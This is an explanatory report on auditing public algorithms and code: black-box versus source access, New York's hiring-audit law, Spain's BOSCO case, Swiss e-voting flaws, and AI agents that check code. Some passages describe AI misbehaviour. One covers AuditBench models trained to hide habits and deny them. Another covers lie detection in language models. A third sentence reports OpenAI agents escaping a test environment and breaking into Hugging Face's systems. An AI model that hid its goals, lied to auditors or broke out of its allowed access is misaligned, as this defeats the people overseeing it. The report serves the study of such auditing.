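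Amsterdam's own staff found the errors during a limited trial. Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* later obtained several versions of the model and results from real applications through a public records request, and published their account in 2025. In both Dutch cities, officials had already stopped using the system when reporters got its files. Governments may be more willing to release a model once they no longer depend on it. If so, audits with the fullest access will tend to come too late to protect anyone from the audited system.

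| Audit | What the auditors had | Time in use | Main finding | Did it need source code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Past scores and criminal records | At least six years | False alarms for 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants who were not arrested again | No |
| *Gender Shades* | Answers to 1,270 photographs | Already on sale | Wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women | No |
| New York chatbot | Answers to questions | About five months | Advice to break the law; no error rate | No |
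| Health-risk score | Scores, costs and medical records | Already in wide use | A fair measure would raise Black patients' share of extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% | No |
| Rotterdam | Model, data and code | About four years | Bias by ethnicity and gender; about 30,000 people scored | It helped, but the model and data mattered more |
| Amsterdam | Model versions and trial results | A trial only | Bias remained after the city revised the model | No, the city found the bias by testing |

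### Is black-box access enough?

Famous audits are a biased sample, because nobody can list the errors that black-box testing missed. Casper and colleagues argue that it misses a great deal. A tester can prove a failure exists by producing one, but a finite number of tests generally can't prove there are none. The 598 random letters would be unlikely to expose a sorter that misbehaves only when a letter contains a particular phrase. An owner who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. When a system gives a bad answer, the tester can't tell whether the model or a filter around it was responsible.

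Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by changing its answers to please conservatives or liberals. Black-box tests could produce many conversations in which it doesn't, but the evidence would be much better if the auditor could also show that none of the model's internal signals record the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques for reading those signals are still imperfect.

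Casper and colleagues value source code mainly because it helps auditors design better tests and trace a failure to its origin. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code", a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Google's claim is partly right about measuring a model's error rate, but not about checking a program that discards pages.

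Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Their main reason is that the same training data or model design can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor who sees only those materials can't be sure what the finished system does. Testing the finished system avoids this problem, costs less, protects trade secrets and lets auditors use the same test on many products.

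They do agree with Casper that black-box tests have blind spots. One of their examples is a setting Facebook introduced around 2017, which gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. As a result, Facebook promoted posts that made people angry, which were unusually likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect this until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider who had seen this weight in 2017 could at least have asked what effect it would have.

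Experiments in 2026 suggest that the value of access depends on the error. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small AI auditors and varied how much of a model they could see, how many queries they could make and how large the auditor was. They used three tasks:

- To estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, auditors gained much more from extra queries and computing power than from seeing inside the model.
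- To detect a developer who secretly answered a query with the model's response to a different one, auditors had to see more than the final prediction. With only that, they did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they made.
- To detect lies by four language models, auditors did slightly better with 100 transcripts and one layer of the model's internal signals than with 3,000 transcripts alone.

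The first result fits ProPublica's experience with COMPAS, where a large set of scores was enough to measure a gap. The second is a problem for Cen and Alur's argument that black-box results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice, because a dishonest owner can make the two differ. However, most of this evidence comes from simplified conditions, and the first two tasks used small artificial models. The lie detectors also performed far worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on.

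More access can even distract an auditor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and to deny them. An AI investigator identified the habit 35.5% of the time through ordinary chat and 58.0% of the time with the best black-box tool, which had a second model write many varied opening texts for the target to continue. Tools for examining the model's internals gave lower success rates than that, and one cut the rate to 22.3%. The investigator sometimes had useful evidence from these tools but failed to draw the right conclusion, so a more skilled one might have gained more from the same access.

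In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted a flaw in each of 24 models that predict the outcome of a stroke. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But the planted flaws were large, and the instructions named the three types of problem to look for. The AI also reported hundreds of other problems. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed the researchers' test, mostly because the effects were too small. An office that received such a list would have to work out which items mattered, though the planted flaw was nearly always at the top.

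Other papers support Casper and colleagues. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), researchers changed a model's internal representation of a concept and often found substantial bias where ordinary tests had found little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) repeats the basic objection to black-box testing, that nobody can test everything a user might type.

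All of these experiments compared access to a model's outputs with access to its internal signals or weights. None gave some auditors the surrounding code or system prompt and withheld it from others, which is the comparison a benefits office would need. The older audits offer only indirect evidence, since an input list or a statement of what the model predicts might have alerted people to the problems in Rotterdam and at the hospitals.

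Owners can also restrict vetted access so tightly that investigators can answer few questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to source code, training data and internal test results at leading AI companies as "currently highly limited".

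### New York's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent "bias audit", no more than a year old, to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Employers must also make information about the audit public, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

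The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audit results, and by November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage job applications. The city kept no central list of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

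The low number doesn't prove that employers were breaking the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to cover it, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the company ignored the law or concluded that it didn't apply. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

Many of the published audits revealed little about the tools. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can make the result almost meaningless. Suppose that a tool selects 20 of the 40 applicants known to belong to one group, and that another 60 applicants didn't give their race. If all 60 belonged to that group, its true selection rate would be 20% if the tool rejected them all and 80% if it selected them all. Compared with a rate of 50% for the most selected group, the published impact ratio would be 1.0, but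 in these extreme cases the true ratio would be 0.4 or 1.6.

When an employer lacks enough real data, the law allows auditors to use test data. One audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how the tool treats anyone. Auditors could also pool data from several employers, so a company might post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. ProPublica had individual scores and outcomes for COMPAS, but readers of these audits usually got only a table of totals and couldn't recalculate much.

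Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, says the city received two complaints in two years. It also says city staff reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors found at least 17.

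## What came out when the source code of official systems was opened?

Most of the auditors who tested algorithms from outside never saw the surrounding code, so their work can't show how much seeing it would have helped. A few legal fights and one planned release give more direct evidence. They concern programs that award electricity discounts, allocate home care, weigh DNA evidence, test drivers' breath and count votes. People wrote the rules for all five, and none contains a language model. In four cases, outsiders who saw the code, or made officials explain it, found faults. The fifth, Spain's BOSCO, is the best known, but no outsider has reported reading its code.

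### BOSCO's refusals

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Since November 2017, electricity companies have had to use BOSCO, a government-made program, to find out who qualifies. The Tribunal Supremo, Spain's Supreme Court, describes the process in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). A company enters the details of the applicant and the household, and BOSCO checks them automatically and shows a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. A refusal comes without reasons, so the applicant has little information to use in a complaint.

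Applicants were the first to notice that something was wrong. Civio, a nonprofit newsroom in Madrid that monitors public bodies, took dozens of calls from people whom BOSCO had wrongly turned down, according to its *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). Civio had also worked with the market regulator on a web tool that let people check their eligibility. To build it, Civio had to turn the regulations into simple questions, much as BOSCO's programmers had, so its staff were well placed to recognize a wrong answer.

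In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results, source code and anything else that would explain how it worked. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* recounts that the ministry didn't reply and Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. In February 2019 the council told the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received papers that included an analysis of BOSCO's functions and a set of use cases, which describe what the program does in particular situations. Civio has since posted both in its case file, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

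These documents confirmed that BOSCO was refusing people who had a right to the discount. Civio later told the Supreme Court about two of the errors. The program turned down widows who qualified, and it demanded from large families a form of consent that the regulations didn't require. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* describes a retired widow who applied on the basis of her income. BOSCO rejected her automatically, although her status as a widowed pensioner entitled her to the discount even if she earned too much.

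Civio had therefore exposed serious errors within about 20 months of BOSCO's launch, without seeing the source code. It reported them to the government and worked with officials to limit the damage. The number of people affected is unknown. In 2019, 1.1 million people were getting the discount out of 5.5 million who might have qualified. But Civio also blamed the complicated application process for this gap, and the program can't have refused people who never applied.

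### Seven years in court

Civio still wanted the code, because programmers can implement a sound design badly and the design documents won't show it. At first the ministry relied mainly on intellectual property. According to El Derecho, it also cited security, but the transparency council rejected that argument in 2019. The council later changed its position on the code and stopped opposing Civio. But a court in Madrid ruled for the government on both grounds in December 2021, and the National Court upheld that decision in April 2024.

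Both courts relied on a report from the ministry official responsible for the computer systems. He warned that an attacker could study the code, find a flaw unknown to anyone else and exploit it before the ministry noticed. The attacker might then reach tax and social security records, learn which applicants were disabled or had suffered domestic violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio replied in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* that properly written code would not contain the passwords to those databases, and that the same government had published the code of Radar Covid, its contact-tracing app.

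The Tribunal Supremo accepted that releasing code carries some risk. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had reported that disclosure makes the vulnerabilities of any program more severe. The judges reasoned that if a danger common to all software were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain the source code of an official program. They held that the law requires officials to weigh the risk in each case, which the lower courts had not done. They found that the government had not described the specific danger from BOSCO well enough, and that any danger was confined to one narrow task. They also noted that the code itself held no applicants' personal data.

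Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright covered the program. The judges replied that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their costs, which matters much less when a public body writes software to carry out a legal duty rather than to sell. They weighed these interests against the fact that an automatic system repeats a mistake for everyone in the same position. They added that Spain had no independent authority to check such programs, and that a description of how BOSCO worked could not show whether its instructions matched the law.

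The judges also argued, much as Raymond did, that openness encourages officials to take more care and that independent readers can find unnoticed vulnerabilities early enough for them to be corrected. But they offered this as a possibility to weigh against the equally hypothetical risk of attack, and did not need to prove that it happens.

The ruling gives the code only to Civio. The judges suggested that the government could reduce the risk to its copyright by making Civio promise confidentiality or by banning it from passing the code on. Such conditions would make this vetted access. As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare the program's criteria with those in the law.

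Civio wrote in its annual report that the ministry had delivered nothing by the end of 2025 and that enforcing the ruling was a goal for 2026. In August 2026, the judgment was still the last entry in Civio's case file. That month Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, described the group as preparing new requests and recording which public bodies were ignoring the precedent. There is no public sign that Civio has received the code, and nobody has published an error found by reading it.

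Civio has counted more than 1,200 Spanish transparency decisions that public bodies failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, so the delay is not unusual. The precedent hasn't settled similar disputes either. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (September 2026) reported that the government of Galicia was refusing to release the model behind an AI system that matches unemployed people with jobs. The government cited unspecified security problems and the loss of its "return on investment".

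Even if the code is released, it may not explain the early refusals. The ministry has had eight years since Civio's first request to change the program, and the current version would not contain mistakes that programmers have already fixed. To find those, Civio would need the old versions and a record of the changes, which open-source projects normally make public.

### Before the votes were cast

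Swiss Post, Switzerland's state-owned postal company, ran an internet voting system made by the Spanish company Scytl. Four cantons were using a version that let each voter check whether the system had recorded the right choice. Swiss Post planned to replace it in 2019 with a version that would also let auditors verify the whole count, and it published the new source code before then, as federal rules required.

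Swiss Post published the source code of its e-voting system on February 7, 2019. Readers had to register and accept conditions, including a waiting period before disclosing any flaw, so this was not quite public access. Critics objected to the terms, and copies soon circulated that people could read without accepting them.

On March 12, less than five weeks later, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague described a critical flaw in a paper called *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*. Rolf Haenni in Bern and Thomas Haines in Norway found it independently. It concerned the stage at which servers shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote to a voter. Each server has to prove that it changed the order of the votes and nothing else. As part of the proof, it commits to certain numbers without revealing them, using a formula like this:

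C = gᵐ × hʳ

The server publishes C = gᵐhʳ, where m is the number it commits to, r is a random number that hides m, and g and h are fixed public values. It should be unable to change m afterward, but this holds only if it doesn't know how h was made from g. Suppose it knows that h = g². Then C = gᵐ⁺²ʳ, and any m and r with the same total m + 2r give the same C. The total is 13 both for m = 3 and r = 5 and for m = 7 and r = 3, so the server can commit to 3 and later present 7 as the committed number.

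Scytl's code let the servers generate these values without proving that they had kept no such secret. A dishonest insider could have replaced votes and still produced a proof that passed every check. Swiss Post answered that an attacker would need control of its computers and inside help. That is true, but the proof was meant to remove the need to trust the people who ran those computers.

Swiss Post also admitted that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had never fully corrected it. The outsiders were therefore the first to make a known flaw public, after which Swiss Post had it fixed quickly. Owners can know of many faults they haven't fixed, and publication may do as much to get those fixed as to uncover new ones.

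Lewis, Pereira and Teague described a second weakness later in March. It allowed a dishonest server to turn valid votes into nonsense while appearing to decrypt them correctly. They then showed that a related problem affected the check for individual voters in the older version, which the four cantons were already using. On March 29, Swiss Post withdrew that version from the national vote on May 19. The authorities found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw in earlier votes.

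Swiss Post was meanwhile running a public hacking contest, with up to 150,000 Swiss francs in rewards. From February 25 to March 24, about 3,200 people signed up to attack the system. They sent 173 reports, and the organizers accepted 16, all minor. Nobody broke in or altered a vote. The serious flaws would have been very hard to find by attacking the website, because only someone who controlled one of Swiss Post's own servers could exploit them. Specialists found them by comparing the code with the mathematics it was supposed to carry out.

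The discovery also helped voters in New South Wales, Australia, which was using Scytl software for online voting in a state election at the time. The state's electoral commission confirmed that its system also had the first flaw and said it would install a fix before counting the votes.

This is the best evidence that publishing official code can help people find errors before they cause harm. Two of the flaws were in a version that no Swiss voter had used, and outsiders reported them within seven weeks. But few official programs would attract the same readers. Internet voting was a national controversy in Switzerland, and a small international community of cryptographers had spent years studying similar systems. The planned launch also gave them a reason to hurry.

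Swiss Post later bought the rights to the code and, from 2021, published a rebuilt version that anyone could read without registering. Véronique Cortier, Alexandre Debant and Pierrick Gaudry, who work in France, soon found a way to learn how people had voted. Swiss Post fixed the problem before trials resumed in June 2023.

### DNA, breath and home care

In the United States, most comparable discoveries have come from lawsuits. New York City's medical examiner began using the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in criminal cases in April 2011. The program estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample, such as one from a gun that more than one person has touched, points to a suspect. It compares the DNA at several locations, calculates a ratio for each and multiplies the ratios together. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect, and one below 1 counts in the suspect's favor.

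For five years, the city refused to let defense experts examine the code. They could still criticize the method, and in 2015 a Brooklyn judge excluded FST results in *People v. Collins* because scientists didn't generally accept the technique. In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the city to give the code to the defense in *United States v. Johnson*, under a confidentiality order. The defense's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the lab had never disclosed. It left out any location where the DNA variants found together made up at least 97% of those in the population.

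Dropping a location can change the result greatly. If three locations have ratios of 10, 5 and 0.1, their product is 5. Without the third, it is 50, and the evidence against the suspect looks ten times stronger. The effect in practice may be much smaller, because a location where nearly everyone's DNA would fit usually provides little information. The medical examiner's office maintained that the program was reliable.

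Adams couldn't share his findings with other defendants' lawyers until Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request. ProPublica then put the code online. Jeanna Matthews, Adams and seven colleagues measured the function's effect in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019). Of 439 samples from the lab's validation study, 104 triggered it. The change pushed results toward including people whose DNA was not in the sample. By then the lab had used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases and replaced it with another program.

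The New Jersey case had a less dramatic result. Police there measured the alcohol in drivers' breath with the Alcotest 7110, made by the German company Dräger. Drivers challenged the device in *State v. Chun*, and in 2007 two firms examined its code. Base One, working for the defense, ran an automatic checker that flagged about 19,400 possible errors, and concluded that the software fell short of industry standards. SysTest, working for Dräger, thought the code was untidy but worked.

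In 2008 the New Jersey Supreme Court largely agreed with SysTest and allowed the results as evidence, with conditions. It also ordered the correction of one real defect, which could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. Thousands of warnings had led to one confirmed error that could produce a wrong result, so messy code was a poor guide to such errors, as it had been with CovidSim. In 2013 the state still hadn't installed the corrected software and told the court it planned to replace the device instead.

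The device's biggest known failure was in its calibration, not its code. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court threw out breath tests taken by more than 20,000 people on machines that a police sergeant had calibrated without a required temperature check. Even a complete reading of the code would not have shown the two firms that he had skipped the check.

In Arkansas, the first sign of trouble was a sudden cut in disabled people's home care. Since January 2016, the state had used a formula to decide how many hours of help each person could have, a decision nurses used to make. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and that the nurse who assessed her couldn't explain why. The formula used about 60 facts from a long questionnaire to place each person in a group, which determined their hours.

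Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued on behalf of people who had lost care. The lawsuits forced officials and the formula's designer to explain how it worked, which revealed two mistakes. The state's software vendor had installed a version that didn't account properly for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, usually too few. Researchers had published the general method for grouping patients years earlier, but the mistakes were in the state's own version, which outsiders couldn't check.

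De Liban won because the state had not properly told the public, when it asked for comments in advance, that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order protecting his clients, and a lower court struck down the rule in 2018. A clear notice with the formula attached would have given disability groups a chance to object before anyone lost care, though they might still have missed the coding errors.

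### Public and court-ordered access

| System | In use from | Who got access | Faults found as a result | Signs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO | November 2017 | Civio won a right to the code in 2025; no known delivery | None from the code | Wrong refusals, which Civio documented by 2019 |
| Swiss Post | New version unused; older one in four cantons | Anyone who registered, from February 2019 | Three cryptographic flaws in seven weeks | Insiders had known of one since 2017 |
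| FST | April 2011 | One defense expert in 2016; everyone from October 2017 | A hidden function that dropped DNA data | Doubts about the method |
| Alcotest | Early 2000s | Two firms in 2007 | One error affecting third samples | None known |
| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | Lawyers, through documents and testimony | Errors for diabetes and cerebral palsy | Sudden cuts in care |

Court-ordered access came after people had already been harmed, because a court needs someone with a complaint. In New York it took about five years. Once Adams had the code, he needed only months to find the hidden function, so the obstacle in this case was access, not a shortage of readers. Defense lawyers had been asking for the code since early on, and each had a client who might go to prison. If the city had published FST in 2011, one of them would very likely have paid an expert to read it, and the expert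 might have found the function several years sooner.

A similar release may not always find readers. Nobody is known to have reported a fault in the VA script during its ten weeks online, although contractors had money at stake. Applicants for an electricity discount have less money than those contractors and usually can't hire a programmer. Finding errors in BOSCO would depend on Civio, which has been asking for the code since 2018 and has the skills to read it.

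Unlike a public website, a court can compel an official to answer questions, as in Arkansas, and it gives each side a reason to pay for expert work. It can also order a correction, although the state may not carry it out, as in New Jersey. But a confidentiality order can keep a discovery from other people with the same problem. Adams found the hidden function under such an order. Until publication, a larger group could not run the program or show how often the function mattered. A sensible court might allow vetted access first and then let the expert publish any error that could affect other cases, even if the code stayed private.

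### From written rules to language models

These programs are easier to check than a language model because their rules are in the code and the same application should get the same answer each time. A reader can follow a widow's application through BOSCO, see which condition disqualifies her and compare it with the regulation. The Tribunal Supremo ordered BOSCO's code released largely so that Civio could make this comparison.

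The same exercise would work for only part of the benefits office's letter sorter. A reader could find a hidden step like FST's in the sorter's ordinary code, but could not find the letters that the model misreads.

Errors like that are also harder to detect from complaints. Suppose that 1,000 eligible widows apply and that 1 in 50 of those refused calls a group like Civio. If a faulty rule refuses them all, the group gets about 20 calls from people with the same problem. If a language model refuses 2% of them, more or less at random, only 20 widows are refused the discount and the group will probably hear from none of them. The harm is smaller, but it could continue for years, and anyone who did call would look like an isolated case.

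To check a model's decisions, outsiders would need a version they could run and a set of test cases with known answers, as Matthews and her colleagues had for FST. The Swiss cryptographers could prove that a dishonest server would pass the checks, so they didn't need test cases. Nobody can yet prove in that way that a language model will read every letter correctly.

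## Can AI systems do the reading that people do not?

Public code often goes unread. Nobody has documented a fault report from the VA script's ten weeks on GitHub, and economists seldom check each other's replication packages. But an AI agent can now read a whole project for about a dollar. If agents can recognize the errors that matter, an office that publishes its code no longer has to hope that an expert will read it. The office can also run the agents itself, so it may not have to publish the code to find those errors.

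### Reading without running

In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,149 machine learning papers from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences. All the papers had public code on GitHub, where users had reported problems reproducing the results. The researchers collected 7,553 of these reports and hid them from the agents. Each agent got a paper and a copy of its code, but had no internet access or record of later changes and could not run anything. It had to list the problems a user would probably hit, starting with the most likely.

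An AI judge then compared the first ten items on each list with the users' reports. For an exact match, the agent had to describe essentially the same problem with the same trigger. A loose match only had to overlap, as when a user and an agent both complained about missing model files but named different ones. These were the results for the ICLR 2026 papers, except that the false alarms come from a separate test on papers from all the conferences:

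| Model | Exact matches | Exact or loose matches | False alarms on repaired code | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.4% | 58.1% | 3.5% | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 54.1% | 2.1% | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.3% | 53.1% | 2.8% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 13.4% | 43.4% | 1.4% | $0.22 |

GPT-5.5 was also the judge, which could have biased the results toward its own lists. A person rechecked 150 of its decisions and agreed with it 85% of the time on whether there was any match. Stronger models have come out since, so an agent could probably do better now.

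The false-alarm test used 150 problems that programmers later fixed. The researchers gave the agent the repaired code and checked whether it still reported the old problem. GPT-5.5 rarely did. However, the test doesn't measure what share of an agent's findings are wrong, because it counts only reports of the repaired problem. An agent that invented ten other problems but didn't report the repaired one would score 0%, the best possible score.

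Two smaller checks suggest that only a minority of the problems the GPT-5.5 agent reports are invented. In the first, the researchers looked at 89 papers for which users had reported one problem and the agent had ranked a different one first. They found concrete evidence in the files for all 89 of the agent's findings, though 27 were mismatches between the instructions and the code, which may not affect any result. In the second, they ran the agent on three projects that had no user reports, which is a very small sample. Of its 18 findings, 14 held up, three were exaggerated and one had no support.

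The agents did best on setups that differed from the paper's description, such as a wrong configuration file. The code may run without errors in these cases, but the mismatch is visible in the files. The agents did worse on crashes late in a run and on code that finishes normally but gives the wrong numbers. Finding these problems often requires running the program and comparing its output with the published figures.

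An AI agent reading the VA script would probably have noticed the undefined terms, but not the repeated $34 million figure, which appeared only in the script's results.

Agents also need to know what the code is for. GPT-5.5 exactly matched 20.9% of the problems when it had only the code and 25.4% when it also had the paper. For a letter sorter, the equivalent of the paper would be the office's policy on vulnerable claimants. An agent that read only the prompt could point out that "vulnerable" is undefined, but it would need the policy to notice a definition that contradicts the office's rules.

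### Where people look

The users' reports in *ReproRepo* also show how unevenly people pay attention. Only 9% of the 12,686 papers accepted by the conferences ended up in the study with at least one relevant report, partly because many of the others had no public code. Among the 1,149 papers that qualified, most had only a handful of reports, while a few had dozens. The true gap is wider, because the researchers left out projects with more than 100 reports.

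People mostly report problems in things they use. NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which researchers publish so that others can build on them. In 2022, 54% of the papers in that track had at least one relevant report, compared with 9% of those in the main conference. Papers about datasets are also more likely to come with public files, which would explain part of the difference.

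An AI agent can check code that people have no interest in reading. GPT-5.5 cost between $1.26 and $1.53 a run in every part of the study, and it found 14 well-supported problems in projects that had received no reports. This matters for a benefits office, whose letter sorter would have no outside users to complain about it. Someone still has to start the agent and read its list of problems.

### When a conference runs the checks

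*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how agents checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at STAI-X 2026, a small conference. Authors had to resolve any problems with their code before their papers could appear in the proceedings. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist stating which command produced each result, how long it took and which data they couldn't share. An agent then had 30 minutes to check each result, and a second agent reviewed its conclusions. Unlike the agents in *ReproRepo*, these could run the code.

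They failed to produce output for 85 of the 133 results. In 68 of those cases, the second agent decided that the authors didn't need to do anything, often because the full experiment would have taken too long or the authors had already explained that some data were private. Sending authors a complaint after every failed run would therefore mostly have wasted their time. But three of the 48 results that did run still needed attention, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

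After people reviewed the proposed complaints, the conference sent 20, covering ten papers, to the authors. Nine concerned a single paper, and 14 were about missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every complaint, although they couldn't always confirm the full result. They sometimes overruled the agent, as when it reported a missing calculation that a reviewer found elsewhere in the same project.

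The agents were not very consistent. Dong and colleagues ran the first audit three more times on 39 results from those ten papers, and the agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them as needing action from the authors. At another conference, MLSys 2026, an agent also found problems that authors then fixed or explained. For some of those papers, it read the authors' training records instead of repeating the training, so its checks depended on those records being accurate.

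A much larger and looser effort examined papers from the ICML conference. For 19 days in the summer of 2026, anyone could pick an accepted paper, point a coding agent at it and publish the results. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people took part and their agents examined 2,226 papers, compared with the 110 studies Brodeur's teams covered. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the ICML papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem and a program that used a different formula from the one in its paper.

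Some of the accusations were wrong. Dong and colleagues report that the organizers withdrew one after finding that the agent had compared running times in different units. Without the units, a program that takes 900 milliseconds looks far slower than one that takes 2 seconds. An author who receives such an accusation has to work out what the agent did before replying, and the accusation may be public in the meantime.

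Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. One participant, posting on Hugging Face, counted 405 claims that the same automated judge had accepted as both verified and false. One was a mathematical statement that was supposed to hold up to and including a certain limit. One agent tested four values below the limit and confirmed the statement, while another tested the limit itself and found that the statement failed there. The second test was better, but a reader who saw only the first verdict would have had no reason to doubt the statement.

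### Old flaws in famous code

AI systems that read code have had their most striking results in finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One let an attacker crash a computer remotely and had been in OpenBSD for 27 years without anyone reporting it. It must date from about 1999, so it was probably in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

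Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automatic tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. The *ReproRepo* agents, in contrast, failed on faults that only running the code would reveal, so reading code and running it can miss different errors. The age of these flaws also suggests that making code public does not ensure early discovery. Both projects had always been public, and many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old, according to Anthropic. Known vulnerabilities in the 11 projects in Alexopoulos's study had lasted about four years on average.

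These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, though others have checked some of them. By May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Anthropic arranged reviews of 1,752 that the model had rated as serious, and outside security firms did nearly all of them. Of the vulnerabilities reviewed, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

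Few of the discoveries have led to repairs. By May 22, Anthropic had told 281 projects about 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 fixes, according to company figures quoted in a message on the security site Openwall (2026). VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that five months into the project only 9.8% of the findings had reached the people who maintain the software, and counted 202 fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the small number of fixes "weird" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic says that people have to check each finding before sending it on, and that this is the slowest step. Longform.social quotes the company as saying that some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design the fixes.

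AI has clearly shortened the time it takes to discover flaws in these programs. The period in which users are at risk may not have shrunk much, though, because it ends only when someone repairs the flaw and users install the new version.

### What the reports cost curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have received both good and bad AI reports. Nearly every phone, car and television contains a copy of curl. Until early 2026 the project paid rewards for reports of vulnerabilities, which attracted people who asked a chatbot to find one and submitted whatever it wrote, sometimes about functions that didn't exist.

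A false report takes real work to reject. Each one occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for between 30 minutes and three hours, wrote Stenberg, the project's founder. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Before the rewards ended, fewer than one report in twenty was real, according to a summary of a talk by Stenberg, in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability:

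hours per real vulnerability = hours per report / share of reports that are real

Stenberg asked people to declare when they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that curl ended the rewards in January 2026 because it received too many bad reports.

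The reports then improved, and by April Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, no longer considered junk reports a problem. About 15–16% of reports now described a real vulnerability, slightly more than before chatbots became common, and many others described an ordinary bug. Better models must have helped, and people also had less reason to send in a guess without a cash reward. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they had seen the same change.

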